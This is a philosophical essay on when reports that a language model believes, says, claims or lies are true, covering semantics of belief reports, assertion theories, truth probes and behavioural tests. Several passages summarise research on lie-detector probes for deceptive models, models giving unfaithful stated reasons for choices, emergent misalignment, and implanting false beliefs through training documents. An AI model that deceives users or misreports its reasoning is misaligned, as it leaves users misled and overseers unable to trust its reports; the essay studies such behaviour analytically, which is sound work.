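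| | "it" = the weights | "it" = the copy | "it" = the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"M" = the weights** | **true** | false | false |
| **"M" = the copy** | false | **true** | false |
| **"M" = the thread** | false | **true** | **true** |

The cells on the main diagonal are true because "I" refers to whoever is thinking, so the thought "I am being tested" is about the thread if the thread is the believer and about the weights if the weights are. The only other true cell is the thread's belief about the copy, a belief that comes from the user's remark.

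On the coindexed reading, "M" and "it" share an index, so "it" refers to whatever "M" refers to, and only the three cells on the diagonal remain. The report is true in all three, so it is determinately true even though neither "M" nor "it" has a determinate referent. Similarly, "Kilimanjaro is as tall as itself" is true although nobody can say exactly where the mountain ends. The de se reading also keeps only the diagonal, since a first-person belief is always about the believer. If "M" and "it" could vary independently, the report would be true on four interpretations and false on five, so it would be indeterminate.

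Coindexing leaves more combinations when there are more candidates. *This Is So Claude!* mentions six ways to think of an AI system's self: as weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a system together with its tools and surroundings. Six candidates would give 36 combinations, and coindexing would keep the six on the diagonal. The report would be determinate only if all six agreed.

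### When the diagonal is mixed

The candidates on the diagonal may differ in what they believe. In the example, M's suspicion came from training and was present everywhere. More often, something odd in one prompt makes M suspicious, while the same weights show no suspicion in thousands of other conversations about recipes and tax forms. The thread believes that it is being tested, but the weights presumably don't. A copy that serves many of these conversations at once is hard to classify. The coindexed report is true in one cell and false in another, so it is indeterminate. The speaker can usually fix this by saying "In this conversation, M believes that it is being tested", which makes the thread the natural subject.

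The truth of a report about change over time can also depend on which candidate M is. Suppose a conversation starts on a quick model that suspects it is being tested, then moves to a reasoning model that doesn't. "M used to believe that it was being tested, but it has changed its mind" is true if M is the thread but false if M is a virtual instance, because the first instance never gave up its suspicion and the second never had it.

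The diagonal may be mixed for "knows" even when it is uniform for "believes". "M knows that it is being tested" can be true only if someone is testing M. In the example behind the table, suppose the user was right about the engineers and nobody is testing anything else. M's belief is then true if M is the copy, but false if M is the weights or the thread. So it is determinately true that M believes it is being tested, but indeterminate whether M knows it.

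M might also be unsure which of the candidates it is. Percus and Sauerland assume for simplicity that subjects never have this kind of doubt, though Lewis's original theory allows it. Suppose M is certain that someone is testing this conversation and that nobody is testing the weights, but can't decide whether it is the thread or the weights. Its pairs ⟨y, v⟩ then include some where y is the thread and some where y is the weights. In the pairs where y is the weights, nobody is testing y, so "M believes that it is being tested" is false on the de se reading. This uncertainty is part of M's state of mind and doesn't make the report indeterminate.

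## Reports of what a model says or claims

People also report M's words without describing its state of mind. If M prints "Mark Twain was born in Missouri," a user could report that M says, claims or believes that Twain was born in Missouri. The "believes" report is true only if M is in a suitable state. The "says" and "claims" reports are about the sentence M produced, which may get its content from English regardless of M's internal state.

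The difference between saying and believing matters when M's categories don't match ours. If M has only the category "Missourish", which includes people who merely grew up in the state, it doesn't believe that Twain was born in Missouri. But it may still have said that he was, because "born in Missouri" means the same in its output as anywhere else. Similarly, a child who thinks "cousin" means any relative can say that her uncle is her cousin. Her statement is false, even though what she has in mind is true.

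### Saying the same thing

In a 1968 paper, "On Saying That", Donald Davidson proposed that a report of speech is really two sentences. "M said that Mark Twain was born in Missouri" amounts to:

Mark Twain was born in Missouri. M said that.

The word "that" refers to the reporter's own utterance of the first sentence, which she produces for comparison and doesn't assert. The report is true if and only if some utterance of M's makes M and the reporter "samesayers", meaning that they have said the same thing, though not necessarily in the same words. M might have answered in French, for example. If M wrote "I was trained last spring", the reporter has to change "I" to "it".

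This account deals with swapped names without using senses. A reporter who says "Samuel Clemens" makes a different utterance from one who says "Mark Twain", and it may not say the same thing as M's utterance. Davidson left it to ordinary judgment whether two utterances say the same thing, and that judgment can vary with the reporter's purpose. A librarian who wants to know where M places the author's birth might accept either name, but a researcher testing whether M knows that Twain was Clemens would not treat the names as interchangeable.

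The account has trouble with "There is a writer who M said was born in Missouri." If we split off the complement clause, we get "was born in Missouri", which has no subject and so isn't a complete claim that M could have made. For simple reports, though, the account requires only that M's utterance mean something. We compare that utterance with our own and don't need to know what M believes.

### What "claims" adds

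Someone can produce a meaningful sentence without claiming that it is true. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give the example of a person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* discusses an influential view on which asserting a proposition involves committing oneself to its truth. We expect people who claim something to defend it against reasonable challenges and to take it back if it turns out to be unsupported. "Says" can imply this commitment, but it also has a weaker use, as when a sign says that the bank is closed. Reports are clearer if they keep "says" for the weaker use and "claims" for the stronger one.

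Claiming is also connected with belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that a person who asserts something represents herself as believing it. But a reporter can say without absurdity that M claims Twain was born in Missouri but doesn't believe it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on Moorean sentences, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models mostly judged, as people do, that these make less sense than ordinary sentences and more sense than contradictions. In one version, a pupil called Robin reads the first clause off a worksheet and adds the second herself. Models accepted her words more often in this version than when she asserted the whole sentence, by an average of 53 percentage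 points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary sentence, acceptance rose by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 with it off.

The models could distinguish claiming from reading aloud, but they seem to have done so by recalling a rule rather than by working out what Robin must believe. Moore's name appeared in more than 89 per cent of the reasoning traces from Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models. The results are some evidence that models have learned the norms for making claims, but they don't show that a model takes on any commitment when it answers a user.

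### The argument that M's words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject even the weaker report. They argue as follows:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.
3. So the output of language models has no literal meaning.

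Their main evidence for the first premise comes from ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. They give similar examples with pronouns and with words such as "tall", whose meaning depends on a comparison. "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker means tall for a five-year-old, and false if she means tall for a human being.

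Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to unambiguous words. Marks on a page are not English words in themselves, since they would mean something else in infinitely many possible languages. To use an English word, they say, a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of English. She can do this without thinking about conventions, as long as her words are connected in the right way to her concepts, so that her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

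To support the second premise, they point out that a model first converts text into numerical codes, and that "bat" gets the same code whether it means the animal or the equipment. The same kind of network can learn from protein structures or brain scans, so they doubt that the model can register that its data are words.

On this view, M's sentences have only "ersatz meaning". Readers give them this meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, as we might with the ants' tracks that happened to form a sentence. "M said that Twain was born in Missouri" is then determinately false taken literally, though it may still be useful to say.

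### Do words need intentions?

The first premise is hard to reconcile with slips of the tongue. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats." What she said is false, and she would lose the point in a quiz, though she didn't intend to use the word "rats." They also describe a doctor who points to a room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that two patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. A nurse who treats the wrong patient at the wrong time can fairly reply that she followed his instructions.

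Stone and Stojnić appeal to the process that produces speech instead of to intentions. This process selects a word from the speaker's vocabulary, and the word's meaning comes from its history in the language. This also explains Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example without mentioning Sita's intention. She selected the word for the animal, so she said something false.

These cases show that a particular intention needn't settle what a particular word means. But the quiz contestant and the doctor both intended to speak English and to tell somebody something, so the cases don't show that something with no intentions could use words. We can extend the point to M only if we also accept the positive account.

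Grindrod reaches the same conclusion another way. He thinks that when the question is about language, it is a mistake to ask whether models meet the conditions for having contentful thoughts. Besides Evans's account of names, he uses Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a word has its meaning because people have kept reproducing it for a purpose it served between speakers and hearers. Similarly, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so. M's words descend from human uses through training, so they can have their usual meanings even if M has no thoughts.

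But history alone doesn't determine which of two words M has used. "Bat" has two histories, and something has to connect M's output to one of them. Pronouns raise the same difficulty. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of English determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the speaker is describing the result of the tickling, and to Stanley if she is comparing two things that happened to Stanley. But we can apply these rules only once we know which of these structures the sentence has. If M prints the sentence, something about M or the conversation has to determine the structure.

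### Do models lack the intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that "bat" enters the network with the same code each time. But a model's activations for an ambiguous word can differ between its senses, as BERT's did, so the single code doesn't show that M treats the animal and the equipment alike.

The intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are also fairly modest. If one of M's states distinguishes the animal from the equipment and helps determine what M prints, it is already something like the link between concept and word that they describe in Sita. They would reply that the state is only about patterns among codes. That is the familiar dispute about what fixes the content of M's states, and the network's design can't settle it. A network of this kind could have learned from proteins instead, but M learned from English text.

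The point about randomness is stronger. Sita may choose among several wordings, but they all express the thought she wants to convey. M's output is partly random, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different runs. This is a reason to doubt that M always has a settled message before it starts to print, but the finished sentence can still have its ordinary English meaning.

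The argument therefore doesn't establish that M's output is meaningless. The first premise is too strong when applied to individual words, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye haven't shown that models have nothing that could function as an intention.

### "The bank is closed"

Suppose M prints "The bank is closed." English has one word "bank" for a place that keeps money and another for the side of a river. The two views give different results depending on what the user typed first:

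| User's message | Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Stone and Stojnić |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I pay in a cheque today?" | no literal meaning, though the user will take it to be about money | M used the word for a place that keeps money |
| "Can I walk along the river today?" | no literal meaning, though the user will take it to be about the riverside | M used the word for the side of a river |
| "Any news?" | no literal meaning, and the user has little reason to prefer either interpretation | depends on which word M selected, if it selected one |

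The entries in the last column assume that M's processing of "bank" matches the conversation. Researchers could check this by comparing M's activations for "bank", as with the two Winston Churchills. After "Any news?", the test might not favour either word. M might have given "bank" a high probability because both words suited what came before, in which case there may be no fact about which one it used.

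A report can still be determinately true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which Sita overhears the sentence about the bat, has no idea which kind the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her word "bat" means whatever the speaker's did. If a user repeats M's sentence in the same way, her "bank" takes its meaning from M's, much as "it" can refer back to "M". "M said that the bank is closed" is then true on both interpretations of M's output. "M said that the place that keeps the money is closed" is true on one and false on the other, so it is indeterminate. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, neither report is true, because M's "bank" has no meaning for the user's word to take on.

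The question about the cheque settles what "bank" means, but "closed" could still mean closed for the day or for good. In that conversation, "M said that the bank is closed" is determinately true, but "M said that the bank has closed for good" may not be.

### When M plays a part or quotes

If M writes, "The brochure says that Twain was born in Tennessee," it makes a claim about the brochure, not about Twain. If a user asks M to play a tour guide and M says, "Twain was born in this very room," the guide makes a claim within the game, but M doesn't. Similarly, an actor who announces on stage that the king is dead isn't claiming that any king has died. Williams and Bayne observe that people tend to worry less about a model's false statements when the prompt asked for fiction.

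Whether M is engaged in a pretence depends on what the people in the conversation understand, not just on whether M has a character. Suppose a bank's hidden instructions tell M to call itself Aria, and a customer asks Aria whether the local branch is open. The customer hasn't agreed to a pretence, so Aria's answer is a claim if M can make claims at all, just as call-centre workers make claims under names their employers gave them. The same applies if M is simulating Anthropic's Assistant character, since that doesn't make an ordinary request for information part of a pretence.

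The philosopher Fintan Mallory disagrees. He holds that people who talk to chatbots are engaging in a kind of make-believe, so all the claims belong to a fictional speaker. Williams and Bayne call this view fictionalism and object that it makes a chatbot differ from a calculator only in being a better prop. A customer who walks to the branch because M said it was open also doesn't seem to be pretending anything, though Mallory can reply that people learn real things through make-believe.

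Sometimes nothing settles whether the game is still going on. Suppose the user asks the guide, "Was he really born here?" and M answers, "He certainly was." The user may be playing along or may want to know. If the conversation supports neither reading over the other, "M said that Twain was born there" is determinately true, but "M claimed that Twain was born there" is indeterminate.

### Can a model make claims at all?

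So far we have assumed that M can claim something when it isn't playing a part. Williams and Bayne give several reasons to think it can. Developers fine-tune models to give accurate information, and models switch between apparently asserting, quoting and pretending. Advanced chatbots also defend, explain or withdraw what they have said when challenged.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, agree that fine-tuning may give a model's outputs the function of describing the world, but argue that this isn't enough for assertion. Because asserting is a social practice with norms, they think an asserter must also be open to sanctions from the people it talks to. Williams and Bayne break this requirement into three parts. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A thermometer with a button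 for reporting errors could recalibrate itself after enough complaints, but losing credibility wouldn't be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think it is bad for current chatbots either.

Perhaps the claims belong to somebody else. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech with a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, where the daughter voices her father's request. This could work for a police department that stands behind the traffic fines its system issues. It works less well for a general chatbot, because nobody at the company has seen M's answer about Twain or decided to endorse it. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that people owe the commitments they make in speech to the particular person they are talking to, and he doubts that assigning these commitments to a chatbot's owner fills the responsibility gap. He concludes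 that either chatbots don't speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the suggestion that we call a model's output "quasi-assertion". Listeners can learn the same thing from a computer as from a human speaker, as when travellers hear their gate announced over an airport loudspeaker. Williams and Bayne prefer "proto-assertion". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is on the way to making claims, but may not fully understand the word or what people expect of someone who makes a claim. They think chatbots also have some features of asserters to some degree, though not the same ones as toddlers.

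If claiming comes in degrees, "M claims that Twain was born in Missouri" may be a borderline case, like "The baby can walk" after a few unsteady steps. Marsili argues similarly, in a talk for the Lisbon research group ArgLab, that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. The uncertainty is about the word "claims" and doesn't affect the report's content. A speaker can remove much of this uncertainty by saying whether she means that M presented the sentence as true and would defend it, or that M is answerable for it.

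The choice should then apply to all of M's statements. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that we can't treat a model's outputs as assertions in general and make exceptions for some topics without good reason. Someone who says that M claims Twain was born in Missouri should also be willing to say that M claims to be conscious, if M says so in the same way, whether or not she believes either claim.

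### Saying, believing and lying

"Says" reports are often determinate when "believes" reports are not. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. Similarly, M might tell the customer with the cheque that the bank is closed, without access to any opening hours. Suppose all the facts about M fit two interpretations, one on which M believes that this bank is closed, and another on which it believes only that banks are usually closed on Sundays and is giving a likely answer. M printed the same English sentence under either interpretation, so it is determinately true that M said the bank is closed, but indeterminate whether M believes it.

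To lie, a speaker has to claim something that she believes is false, and many definitions also require an intention to deceive. So "M lied about the bank" is determinately true only if M determinately claimed the bank is closed and determinately believed it was open. A transcript can show what M said, but showing that M lied also requires evidence of what it believed. If M was only guessing, it didn't lie, even if the bank was open. "Bullshit" might be a better word, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. A paper by Hicks and colleagues, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, uses the word this way. Despite its title, *The Polite Liar* similarly argues that training has made models polite to users and indifferent to whether what they say is true.

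The claim and the belief must also match in content. Suppose M thinks that Twain and Clemens are two different men, believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri, and tells a user that Samuel Clemens was born in Tennessee. On the de re reading, M has denied something it believes of that man, but it has still answered honestly.

Finally, the one who makes the claim must be the one who has the belief. Suppose a bank's managers instruct M to tell customers that a branch has closed for repairs, when both they and M know that it has closed permanently. M has lied if it makes the claim itself and, if lying requires it, intends to deceive, but if M only passes on the managers' words, the managers have lied.

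## What experiments on belief in models show about content

Researchers have examined models' activations, the confidence of their answers and the choices they make for evidence of what the models believe. They have found states that resemble beliefs in several ways, but it is harder to tell from the experiments exactly what those states are about.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a classifier that predicts, from a model's activations alone, whether the statement the model has just read is true. Many researchers train their probes on simple true and false sentences that Marks and Tegmark (2023) put together for *The Geometry of Truth*. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) took 800 sentences of each kind and recorded the activations at the last token of each one, at a chosen layer (one stage of the network's computation).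 They then fitted a formula of this form:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To get w·h, we multiply each activation by its weight and add the results. With only two activations, weights of (2, −1) and b = 0, a statement with activations (1.5, 1) would score 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, which makes P(true) about 0.88. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

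Researchers then test the probe on new statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that was right about 94 per cent of unambiguous statements. The probe's only input is the model's activations, so they must carry information that separates the true statements from the false ones.

But a network can carry information it never uses, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. To test whether it uses the information, researchers change the activations along the direction the weights define. In the small example, subtracting 0.8 times the weights turns (1.5, 1) into (−0.1, 1.8). This lowers the score from 2 to −2 and P(true) to about 0.12. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and found that such changes could make a large model treat a true statement as false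 or a false one as true.

Even this leaves doubt about what the direction stands for, because changing it would have the same effect on a true-or-false question if it stood for "I am about to answer True".

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

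- **Accuracy:** where the model ought to know the answers, most of the beliefs we read off should be true.
- **Coherence:** the beliefs should be roughly consistent and shouldn't change with the wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same result. The method should also work for statements joined by words such as "and".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
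- **Use:** the model should use the state as a belief when it works out what to output.

Their example of use avoids the problem with true-or-false questions. Someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending the newspaper. Changing a state that merely prepared the answer "True" would not have that effect.

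The accuracy condition is a version of the principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept in principle that a model trained on bad evidence could have reasonable but false beliefs. They require truth because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. The uniformity condition is partly for researchers' convenience. A model with a separate truth direction for each subject would still track the truth, but researchers couldn't read off its beliefs about a new subject. So failing the uniformity condition wouldn't make "M believes that Twain was born in Missouri" false. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation of truth.

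### From failures with "not" to better probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, and the probes scored well. Levinstein and Herrmann later noticed that the data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance. This happened even when they also trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

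Later work suggests an explanation. According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues found two relevant directions in models' activations, a general one for truth and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. In a simplified version, the second direction marks whether the claim would be true without the "not":

| Statement | Truth of the statement | Truth without the "not" | Sum |
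|---|---|---|---|
| Twain was born in Missouri | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Twain was born in Tennessee | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Twain was not born in Tennessee | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Twain was not born in Missouri | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on sentences like the first two can rely on the sum, which is useless for the last two. Training on all four kinds of sentence pushes the probe towards using the first column. So the early probes may have mixed up two features that matched on every sentence in their training data.

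Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the main channel carrying information between layers, and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did very well on accuracy. Steering their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior, so they also met the use condition. Coherence was only moderate. Training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which counts towards uniformity. The results for single heads were especially encouraging, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

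This is good evidence against the view that probes find only quirks of a particular set of sentences. But the coherence is only moderate, so a state that handles "Twain was born in Missouri" correctly may be less dependable for "Twain was born in Missouri and never lived in Ohio". A report with a complicated complement clause therefore needs its own test.

Meeting the four conditions also doesn't show that the state stands for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "believed by most Westerners" as a rival interpretation coherent enough to meet them. "True in the world of a certain novel" could also be perfectly coherent, if the novel is.

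### What a score of 95 per cent leaves open

Suppose researchers test a probe on 1,000 statements, and "true" and "widely asserted" give different labels for only 30 of them. Those 30 might include "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", which is widely asserted but false, and "Mark Twain was not born in a submarine", which is true but rarely asserted.

The probe gives the right label for truth on 950 statements. Let k be the number of the 30 disputed statements on which it agrees with truth. It then agrees with both properties on 950 − k of the other 970 statements, and with "widely asserted" on the remaining 30 − k disputed ones. Its total for "widely asserted" is:

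(950 − k) + (30 − k) = 980 − 2k

Since k can be anything from 0 to 30, that total lies between 920 and 980. A probe that is 95 per cent accurate for truth is therefore between 92 and 98 per cent accurate for the rival, and the two scores are equal if k is 15.

The remedy is to look at the disputed statements separately. If the probe agrees with truth on 28 of the 30, its overall score for "widely asserted" is still high, at 92.4 per cent, but nearly all the evidence that could distinguish the two favours truth. Testing the probe on hundreds of disputed statements would be better still.

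Some rivals are harder to separate. To label a statement, researchers have to know whether it is true, so they choose uncontroversial ones. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "true" and "true and easily verifiable online" will then apply to the same statements in the data. Adding truths that nobody can check would separate the two, but that is harder than adding negations.

A probe may also be reading what the model is about to output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that if a model answers truthfully in every training example, a probe could be reading either the correct answer or the coming output. In its experiments, probes trained only on truthful contexts still read the correct answer in the middle layers when the model was deceptive, but gave reversed results in later layers. The paper recommends training on deceptive contexts as well, and breaking the link between the correct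 answer and the symbol the model has to print. It also cautions that a probe's doing worse than chance doesn't by itself show that the model no longer represents the correct answer.

A probe's training sentences affect its results more than we might expect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying or deception. They differed mainly in their training data, which determined how well they separated the intended concept from others that happened to occur alongside it. A probe trained on bare factual sentences could perform poorly when the same kind of material appeared in a chat.

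Sometimes the mathematics of a task prevents linear probes from distinguishing two contents. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes models that read long sequences of symbols from processes with hidden states. Such a model might track the probability of each hidden state, or only the probability of each possible next symbol. These are different contents, since "the process is in its second state" does not mean the same as "the next symbol will be C". But for a process called Mess3, a linear formula converts each set of probabilities into the other. Any linear probe for one is therefore also a linear probe for the other, and no amount of data would tell them apart.

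A test sample can give us at most an extension, that is, which of the sampled statements have a property in the actual world. The content of a belief depends on an intension, which also covers other possible worlds. In a world where Twain was born in Tennessee and every biographer copied the same mistake, "Twain was born in Missouri" is widely asserted and false. Our sample gives us no evidence about that world, even if the labels "true" and "widely asserted" agree on every sampled statement.

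### Degrees of belief and the probability of a word

Researchers also measure how strongly a model believes something. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) divide the usual methods into three kinds. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or look up the probability the model gives to a word such as "True".

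The last method has to infer confidence in a proposition from the probability of a token, and the two can be very different. Suppose M completes "Mark Twain was born in" and gives "Florida" a probability of 0.6, "Missouri" 0.2 and "1835" 0.1. M could still be certain that Twain was born in Missouri, since Florida is the name of the Missouri village where he was born.

A yes-or-no question helps, but Keeling and Street find problems with each way of turning the result into a degree of belief:

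1. We could use the probability of "Yes". But M might also answer "yes", "sure" or "absolutely".
2. We could add up the probabilities of all the words that mean yes. But some of the remaining probability will go to irrelevant words such as "triangle", which have nothing to do with doubt.
3. We could divide the total for yes by the combined total for yes and no, as Hofweber and colleagues do. But this throws out "probably" and "unsure" along with "triangle", although they express perfectly good attitudes.

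If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "probably" a probability of 0.12, we have no obvious way to combine the two, because how likely a word is and how much confidence it expresses are different scales. The probabilities also change when we reword the question, and nothing makes one wording the right one.

Counting answers has a different problem, which is that the counts depend on a setting in the software that picks tokens. The setting is called temperature, T, and it makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. If x is the network's raw score for a token, the token's probability is proportional to e^(x/T). Suppose M answers only yes or no, and says yes 80 per cent of the time when T is 1. It will say yes about 94 per cent of the time when T is 0.5, and about 67 per cent when T is 2. Changing T leaves M's weights, and so presumably its beliefs, unchanged.

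Keeling and Street suggest setting the temperature T to 1, the usual value in training, and not cutting off unlikely words. They still see no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer matches the strength of a belief. The two don't match in people, since someone who is 80 per cent sure that Twain was born in Missouri will normally say "Missouri" every time we ask, not four times out of five.

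They conclude that models plausibly have degrees of belief, but that the evidence was inconclusive and the measurements might be generally wrong. Smolin and Wilder's later experiments address part of this worry, because their number for each case didn't rest on a single prompt or formula. The number may still depend on how a model takes in evidence. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that models revised their probabilities almost ideally when given evidence in some ways, but when given it in other ways they used a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task itself.

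None of these methods identifies which proposition a model believes, because the researcher supplies the proposition in the question. If M gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8, the 0.8 might be its confidence that Twain was born in Missouri, or its estimate of how often "Yes" would come next in that kind of text.

### Stated reasons and reasons that fit the choices

If M says that it chose something because it was safer, its choices may show whether safety made the difference. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The model had to choose one option and name the attribute that mattered most. They tested four model families, with and without extended reasoning.

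Freedman and Toni estimated a weight for each attribute from each model's choices on 400 problems. They multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute, counting one step, such as low to medium, as 1. Suppose safety has a weight of 1 and efficacy 1.5. If drug A is two steps better on safety and drug B is one step better on efficacy, safety contributes 2 in favour of A and efficacy contributes 1.5 in favour of B. If the drugs are otherwise equal, the formula predicts that the model will choose A because of safety.

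The formula predicted the models' choices on new problems 80.4 per cent of the time, but the models named the attribute that best explained their choice only 61.0 per cent of the time. They named a different attribute in 42.0 per cent of cases when the two strongest attributes contributed about equally, compared with 11.0 per cent when one was clearly ahead.

Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases where the stated and calculated reasons differed. Removing the information about the calculated reason changed the model's choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the stated reason. So the formula was usually the better guide to what affected the choice, although the stated reason often mattered too.

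"M believes that drug A is safer" can therefore be true even when "M chose A because it believed A was safer" is false. The models did respond to what the attributes meant. When Freedman and Toni replaced one with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named it less than half a per cent of the time. But the formula contains only the four attributes the researchers wrote into it, so the same choices would fit it even if M's weight for "safety" were really a weight for whatever regulators tend to approve.

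### Why readings of activations need behaviour as well

Friedman and Duede argue that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide what she says, and both have to be fairly coherent. But her belief should follow the evidence and stay the same across settings, while what she accepts depends on what she is doing. To tell which state M is in, we would have to change what is at stake while keeping the evidence the same.

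Suppose a model answers in a quiz that Twain was born in Missouri, but refuses to have that engraved on a monument. Perhaps it accepted the claim only for the quiz, without believing it. But people also double-check things they believe before having them carved in stone, so we would need to see how the model behaves in many situations to tell whether it believes the claim.

Behaviour can also show that researchers were looking for the wrong concept. Friedman and Duede mention that probes of Othello-GPT gave very different results depending on whether researchers sorted the squares into black and white or into "my turn" and "your turn". A player who treats a disc differently whenever the turn changes is probably thinking of it as "mine" or "yours" rather than by its colour.

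Sturgeon and colleagues combined probes with tests of behaviour. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, either from sample answers alone or with a longer course of character training. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. They then put false claims in the model's mouth, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A separate test checked whether the model reasoned from the claim. In the table, a shift of 1 would move a claim from the average score of false statements to that of true ones:

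| Training | Shift in the probe's score | Model defends the claim | Model reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model was tested on different claims from the others, and its probe figure is for falsehoods about historical evils, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the longer character training changed behaviour about as much as emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe's score less than half as much. A model that defends the aether and reasons from it may believe in it, or may be thoroughly playing a role. By the trade-off argument, we can't tell which from its answers alone. The probe results support the second explanation, but only if the probe measures belief.

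To separate truth from what a character would say, Sturgeon and colleagues compared falsehoods a historical figure would have believed with falsehoods the same figure would have rejected. When the model played the figure, probe scores fell less for the falsehoods the figure would have believed. However, they acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. A prompt about Darwin makes the aether a more likely topic, so a probe that partly tracked likelihood could produce the same pattern.

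### Can tests leave only one content?

Each added test can exclude some rivals:

| Added test | Rival content or state |
|---|---|
| negated statements | the claim is true without the "not" |
| popular errors and truths that people rarely state | the claim is widely asserted |
| contexts where the model answers falsely | the model is about to output this |
| paraphrases and translations | the sentence has a familiar wording |
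| practical tasks after a change to the activations | information that the model never uses |
| different stakes with the same evidence | acceptance for present purposes |

Researchers can also change what a model is trained on. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on documents that all supported a false claim. The models often came to reason with the claim much as they did with genuine knowledge, and their activations represented it in a similar way, although claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were less stable. The models' states therefore depended on what the documents supported, as the beliefs of a person misled by books would depend on what the books said.

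That result alone can't distinguish "true" from "widely asserted" as the state's content, because the documents made the claim look like both. A better experiment would use documents that say nearly every biography of an invented writer gives Ohio as the birthplace, and then explain convincingly that the biographies all copied one clerk's mistake. If the model's state still favours Ohio, it may stand for what people assert. If it favours the corrected birthplace, and the model uses that birthplace to plan a trip to the writer's first home, "widely asserted" is a poor account of its content. Experiments like this are relevant to the intension because they show how the state would have differed if the books had been wrong.

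No finite number of tests can exclude every rival interpretation. Someone can always propose that the state stands for "true or never tested", which fits all the results we will ever have. Lewis's principle of preferring natural properties excludes this rival, but no experiment on M could establish that principle.

A truth probe also leaves open what M takes a sentence to mean. If M accepts "Mark Twain was born in Missouri", it might still have only the broader category "Missourish", which covers anyone connected with Missouri. Walt Disney is a good test because he was born in Chicago but spent part of his childhood in Missouri. If M's state marks "Walt Disney was born in Missouri" as false, and does the same for other people who lived in Missouri but were born elsewhere, we can rule out "Missourish".

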